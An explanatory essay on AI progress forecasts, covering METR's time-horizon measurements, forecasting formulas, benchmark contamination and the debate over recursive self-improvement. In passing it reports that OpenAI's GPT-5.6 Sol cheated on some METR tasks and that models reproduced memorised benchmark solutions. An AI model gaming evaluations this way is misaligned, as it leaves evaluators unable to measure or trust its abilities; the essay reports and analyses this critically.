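In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes a few seconds, the model picks the file most likely to contain a password. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing financial trades 30 times faster. A computer scores every answer.

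METR first timed people. It paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. AI models then tried each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are the numbers that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. Its curve then gives a success rate of about 86% on ten-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks.

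The last step was to plot each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points from 2019 to early 2025 lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249). Kwa and colleagues extended the line, which would reach a month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

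### Longer horizons and too few long tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The doubling time over the whole period was 196 days, the same as METR's latest figure under the old version. It was 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

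| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows are the January estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again* by Cotra, who now works at METR. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks.

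That model also gives a fair test of the original trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every 212 days, it would have grown from one hour in February 2025 to a little over three hours a year later. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is well above that, so progress on METR's tasks had sped up.

Soon afterwards METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models. In May it added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR couldn't settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Under the last rule, the model had already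 passed the horizon of one work month that Kwa and colleagues had expected around 2030.

In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

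### How solid is the trend?

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. METR's calculation treats the human times as exact and ignores failed attempts, though only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks in the 2025 study succeeded. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with these uncertainties included, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, but one that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks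 to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it.

Equal steps on the chart also aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each task was for AI directly from the results of 26 systems. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Crossing this easy stretch probably explains some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it can't explain the growth since then, which all took place above 30 minutes.

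### Turning a trend into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait for any target is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon).

An increase from 16 to 167 hours is a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. That takes 24 months if the doubling time is seven months, and 14 months if it is four. The next table adds METR's fastest trend, 89 days, and some other targets. For 80% reliability, the table starts from 3.2 hours, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

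| Target | Doublings | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 50% success | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Work month, 80% success | 5.7 | 40 months | 23 months | 17 months |
| Work year, 50% success | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months | 20 months |
| Work year, 80% success | 9.3 | 65 months | 37 months | 27 months |

These dates run from March 2027 to October 2031, counting from May 2026, when METR gave 16 hours as the limit of what it could measure. Every cell uses the same measurement, so the whole spread comes from the choice of target and trend. The starting point matters less. If the true horizon in May was only eight hours, every date would be one doubling time later.

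METR's data don't show which target corresponds to AGI or any other milestone. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so its scale reflects how long a task would take a new employee rather than someone who knows the project.

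The doubling time doesn't have to stay constant either. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 9.3 doublings in the bottom row then take 25 months instead of 37, and after 40 months the horizon is infinite. An infinite horizon would mean only that AI was at least as likely to succeed at long tasks as at short ones. People who disagree about whether doublings will get easier can therefore get very different dates from the same chart.

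### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025, and has revised its forecasts several times since. Its model predicts, among other things, when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is the project's name for an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human programmers.

The forecasting model originally used time horizons to set the requirement. The forecasters chose the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, and estimated from past AI models how much effective computation would produce it. The forecasting model then calculated when companies would reach that level, allowing for growth in computing power and help from AI in research.

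The dates moved later and then earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. By the winter of 2025–26, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was early 2032, largely because a new version of the model included a smaller speedup from partly automated research. In April 2026 it moved to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by about as much. The AI Futures Project explained that version 1.1 of METR's tasks showed a faster trend and that new models had stayed on it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

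At a constant four-month doubling time, that last change alone brings the date forward by about six months. METR hadn't measured the requirement, so this part of the revision was a change of opinion about what a horizon means.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In its simple form, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate, so

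wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. But current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in a survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A study by METR found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. At 1.04, the wait would be 44 months.

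Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, revenue and uplift. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because he chose the inputs for all three. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but wrote that they might still have been biased towards their existing views.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with events, a check that didn't depend on the model. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but much closer than a forecast of little change would have been.

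The largest revision came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical speed.

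Lifland and colleagues also ran several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the new evidence, the median was February 2027. Yet less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They acknowledged that the model needs repair, and its dates deserve less trust until they find out what went wrong. The error doesn't mean the new dates are too early, because progress was faster than the model had predicted.

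### Do benchmarks measure useful ability?

All these forecasts assume that test scores reflect an ability that matters outside the test. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the scores often don't, and their best example is SWE-bench Verified. This was a standard programming test made of real problems from public software projects, and the top models scored about 80% on it.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had checked 138 problems that one strong model couldn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. This is contamination, which happens when a benchmark's problems or answers get into the training data.

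Contamination makes models look better than they are, while a test that rejects correct answers makes them look worse. The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it covered (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were flawed. The full share is probably well below 59.4%, because the audit covered problems that a model had trouble with. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 84%. Scores could therefore no longer distinguish an excellent programmer from a model that had memorised answers.

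Landgrebe and Smith add that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, when it came out. They rightly caution that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

Kwa and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified only to check METR's trend. They got a doubling time of about 70 days on it, against 104 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They distrusted the shorter figure because the benchmark's labels for how long people need seemed too low for its easiest problems. METR also keeps most of its tasks private, which limits contamination. Keeping them private doesn't prevent models from cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, or make the tasks typical of real work.

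### Scores and paid work

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much their tasks differed from ordinary work. They gave each longer task a point for each of 16 "messy" features it had, such as a changing environment or a scarce resource. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, but the study included no task as messy as writing a research paper.

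In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published success rates in a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a trained model. The September announcement shows that agents can complete some tasks that take people days, but the success rates published in November are for much shorter tasks.

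Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with the forecasts. Extrapolating METR's trend to September gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which puts those horizons at about 12 and nine minutes. Comparing the same models gives ratios of 33 and 41. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

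Part of the gap may come from measurement. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths are times for its own researchers, the same task would count as much longer on METR's scale. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of requests at every length are impossible, even a perfect system can't succeed more than 80% of the time. An 80% horizon is therefore a harsh measure of performance on real work, and the 46% figure for two- to four-hour tasks gives a better idea of what the agents can do.

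The usual reply to doubts about benchmarks is that many different measures have risen together. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and its programming tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Contamination can't explain why customers pay. But the measures aren't fully independent, because companies train their models on checkable tasks like those in most benchmarks. Revenue also depends on prices and marketing. Together, the measures are good evidence that AI ability is growing, but much weaker evidence about how long a task AI can handle in an ordinary job.

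A constant gap between benchmarks and real work matters less for forecast dates than a growing one. If the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but doubles just as quickly, it stays five doublings behind. This delays every date by 20 months at a four-month doubling time, or 35 months at seven. If it also doubles more slowly, the delay gets longer as the target gets harder. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only four months at one company, so it can't yet show that the difference will last. The two sides disagree less about benchmarks themselves. In a joint statement, *AI 2027* and the sceptical essay *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that AI might still fail at everyday tasks after most existing benchmarks were solved.

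### What would count as a slowdown?

One disappointing model wouldn't show that progress had slowed. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if the doubling time is four months. Models share much of that error, so comparisons between them are more precise than the interval suggests, but establishing a change in the trend would still take several releases.

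A forecast is testable if it gives a number and a date in advance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonably good arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of just over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically.

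*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would fall back from about tenfold a year to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, but they can't keep increasing it that fast once such training takes up a large share of their computing power.

If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, it should reach 96 hours by February 2027 if it doubles every four months, but only about 39 hours if it follows the old trend of doubling every seven. A result near 39 hours, on a test with enough long tasks to measure it, would mean a return to the old trend. A result below 24 hours would mean the horizon had doubled less than once in a year, much slower than the old trend. METR's older tasks couldn't have been used to measure either outcome, since they stop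 being reliable at 16 hours.

Horizons on real work could also stall while benchmark scores keep rising. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours would be worth tracking, as long as the company keeps publishing it and researchers don't start assigning harder tasks as the agents improve. If the rate stayed near 46% for a year on a fixed set of tasks, that would be strong evidence against forecasts that AI will replace researchers in 2027, regardless of METR's trend.

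## Will AI that improves AI lead to an explosion in capability?

The forecasts that moved to 2027 moved mainly because AI seemed to be speeding up the research that improves it. The idea that this process could lead to an explosion in capability goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In a 1965 passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI.

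I. J. Good described a mechanism but not its speed. A machine could take forty years to design a better machine, or find only tiny improvements.

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers added the premise that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this premise, if people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 50 generations intelligence has increased 117-fold. In support, he argued that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer.

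Even if each generation of AI can build a better one, that doesn't tell us when a given generation will arrive. Suppose the first generation takes a year. The first 50 would take just under ten years in total if each took 10% less time than the one before, but about 1,160 years if each took 10% more.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the premise and gives five reasons to think that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are too ambitious. One is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Another is that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. Chess programs' ratings, for example, rose roughly linearly while their computing power grew exponentially. The comparison with Turing is about differences between people,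 so it gives little evidence about whether the proportion would hold for dozens of generations of machines.

Thorstad is right that Chalmers's premise has little support. But the example of chips also shows how progress can continue when ideas get harder to find. Chip density kept doubling for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. An AI company might be able to add researchers much faster, by running more copies of an AI that does research.

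### When would each doubling come sooner than the last?

A short calculation shows what an explosion requires. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let I be the total research effort so far. Suppose that

A = I^r,

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when I doubles. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. In suitable units,

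dI/dt = A.

For A to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI researchers supply that effort twice as fast. Dividing the first factor by the second gives

time for this doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take about three years and five months under the equation. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the work.

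No real process would double infinitely many times in a finite period. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, but no doubling can take less than a month because new models have to be trained and tested. The first eight doublings then take about 38 months, and after that the pace holds steady at one doubling a month. Growth would still be 4,096-fold a year, though finite.

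A burst of progress is possible even if r doesn't exceed 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That would speed up progress immediately, and r determines whether the pace then rises or falls.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of total research effort. Total research effort is hard to measure. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, r is 1.6 when total effort doubles each year but only 0.8 when it quadruples. Companies don't publish enough about their research to show which is closer to the truth, and it isn't obvious how to combine hours of thought and hours of experiments into one total.

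Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.83 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep unusually good records of what each change achieved. They got values above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. For AI, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. He spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 58% chance that r exceeds 1. The range reflects his judgement as well as data, and it includes both progress that soon slows down and progress that keeps accelerating.

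The calculation above also leaves out computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests run on chips, whose number doesn't grow when software improves. A common way to account for this is to assume that research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers with a fixed number of chips then raises effort by only 41% (a factor of √2), and r has to exceed 2 for doublings to speed up.

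| r | Each doubling compared with the last, if only labour matters | If experiments matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | the same | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1.26 times |
| 2 | 0.71 times | the same |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 0.86 times |

This change lowers the probability of accelerating progress under Davidson's distribution from 58% to 27%. The true effect may be smaller, because an estimate of r can already reflect some of the limits on experiments. Better software would also reduce the compute that experiments need, an effect the table does not include.

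Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, extends the point about experiments with simulations in which agents search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. Intelligence helps the agents choose what to test but doesn't shorten the tests. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit, and in 902 when a test took 100, though the two settings also differed in other ways. Slow tests are a serious obstacle to an AI inventing new medicines within days. As Luuk acknowledges, they matter less for AI research, where everything happens on computers. Still, a large training run takes weeks or months, however clever its designer is.

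### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most of this argument relied on economic models and records of past software. METR then got an unusually close look at Anthropic, which was using AI heavily in its own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

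The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so models that Anthropic never released could count too. Scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

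Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. These tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be graded, and METR says it is uncertain how the finding relates to broader ability.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Its staff thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. One researcher said in an interview that some experiments were never run in the past because programming an idea could take up to two days, and that people now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI wasn't yet making highly significant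 contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. Anthropic said the reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable.

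Salvaggio is suspicious of the timing, because the assessment came out about two weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might like to hear that a company's research is accelerating. But METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, and Anthropic had been more cautious than METR in August. Anthropic wrote in the public version of a document that month that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

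The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI, and the company counts a doubling it only expects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the doubling threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

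### What a doubled pace implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's result. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted material.) Overall progress comes from better software and more training computation. If each used to contribute half, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If software used to contribute two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. If experiments count as much as labour, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she guesses that the speed-up in labour is now about tenfold.

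Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own calculation, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If she is right, the returns diminish steeply, since making researchers ten times as fast only doubled the pace of progress.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index also began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost from large-scale reasoning training a year later. If so, each company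 would have sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice.

This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and it would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. It fits less well with METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the extra speed now, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for that guess. Outsiders have good reason to believe Anthropic sped up, but weaker reason to believe AI was the main cause.

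*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions people drew from the METR report. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and Davidson thinks the evidence for this is strong. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until there is superintelligence, and the report changed his mind about this only moderately. He divides the feedback loop behind this acceleration into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The report made him think the first link was much stronger than he had believed and the third slightly stronger.

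Computing power could limit the middle link. On the most pessimistic view, which Davidson says some economists have endorsed, extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power accelerates too. That view is wrong if METR is right that the pace doubled mostly because of AI. Milder versions could still be true, since experiments might become the bottleneck later, or some of the best algorithms might show their value only in very large training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but a year isn't long enough to settle the question. Davidson concludes that it "could go either way", but adds that progress would become two to three times as fast after full automation even if it didn't keep accelerating.

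### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel had been one of the better-known doubters of short timelines. He argued that language models can't learn on the job as people do, and earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

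He cites METR's report and some figures from the companies. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers are relying on AI much more, but the companies' use of AI may rise much faster than what they discover.

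Patel argues mainly from mathematics, where language models went from adding unreliably in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026. Ord had pointed out that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof may be valuable mostly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and don't much mind if nobody knows why it works. A machine that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

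Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have built it two years earlier, because the main ingredients were already known. He may be right, but it is much easier to see which ingredients mattered now that we know the answer. In 2015 a machine would have had to try many other combinations too, and testing them would have cost money.

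Critics replied that AI research isn't as easy to check as mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel discusses a comment by Cindy Wu, who objected that deciding what to measure is most of the work of building AGI, since a system trained to raise a score may learn to game it. Patel answered that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text that its developers held back from training. Others could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that real breakthroughs improve many scores at once. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation but also turned out to be good at generating images.

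Several unrelated measures are harder to game than one. But Wu's objection still has force, because METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol after it cheated, and when AI models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Checking a result can also cost more in AI research than in mathematics. Lean can check a proof at little cost, so a model can fail thousands of times and try again. A company may have to spend weeks and a great deal of money to find out whether a new training method works at full scale. It can run small trials first, but some methods behave differently in large models. Even if AI research can be checked in principle, feedback may come too slowly for progress like that in mathematics.

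Wu had also said that Patel assumed AI would produce the necessary training data. To find out how much data had mattered, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with network designs from the same years. Better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because of better filtering and better synthetic text, which experts in machine learning can produce without knowing much about other subjects. This is useful evidence that AI researchers could improve the data without outside help, but it doesn't cover what a model needs to learn a job from colleagues and customers, which was Patel's earlier objection.

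Patel still accepts that the objection describes current models, and says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. He expects automated AI researchers that are good at their narrow specialty to find learning methods that make AI good at everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) questions whether automating AI research would lead to superintelligence in every domain, and notes that companies have narrowed their aim to coding and AI research. Patel is right that past advances spread widely, but nobody knows whether future ones will spread to skills for which there is no good score.

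### Ramez Naam's case against an explosion

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026) appeared in September, about six weeks before METR's report. Naam, a technology writer known for optimistic and accurate predictions about solar power, agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

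Naam first argues that AI can't yet do most real research tasks from start to finish, citing the low success rates from OpenAI discussed earlier. Second, he argues that returns diminish, so a large gain in an AI's scores produces a much smaller gain in the speed of research. This agrees with Cotra's arithmetic, although she expects faster progress. Naam also argues that companies have kept up the pace of progress only by spending exponentially more, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing down. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes similar work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had required more research spending than the last.

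Naam's remaining argument was that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report is evidence against at least part of this, although a doubled pace is not runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain, at least for Anthropic. Naam didn't have those data in September, and people closer to the field had also expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

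The figure of five to ten depends on a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Robinson (2026), whose *RSI Simulator* turns the same kind of model into a game, warns that the results depend heavily on the inputs. Naam also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

A simplified version of the loop makes it possible to compare Naam's figure with METR's. Suppose that every gain in AI leads to a further gain f times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is

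1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f)

times the original gain, as long as f is less than 1. At 1 or above, the loop sustains itself. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, f is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback makes progress 11% to 25% faster than it would otherwise be. METR's central figures imply a stronger loop. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised it from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate. That is a factor of 1.67, which makes f equal to 0.4. With 80% credited to AI throughout, METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives values of f from 0.07 to 0.52, so Naam's estimate is near the low end but still inside it.

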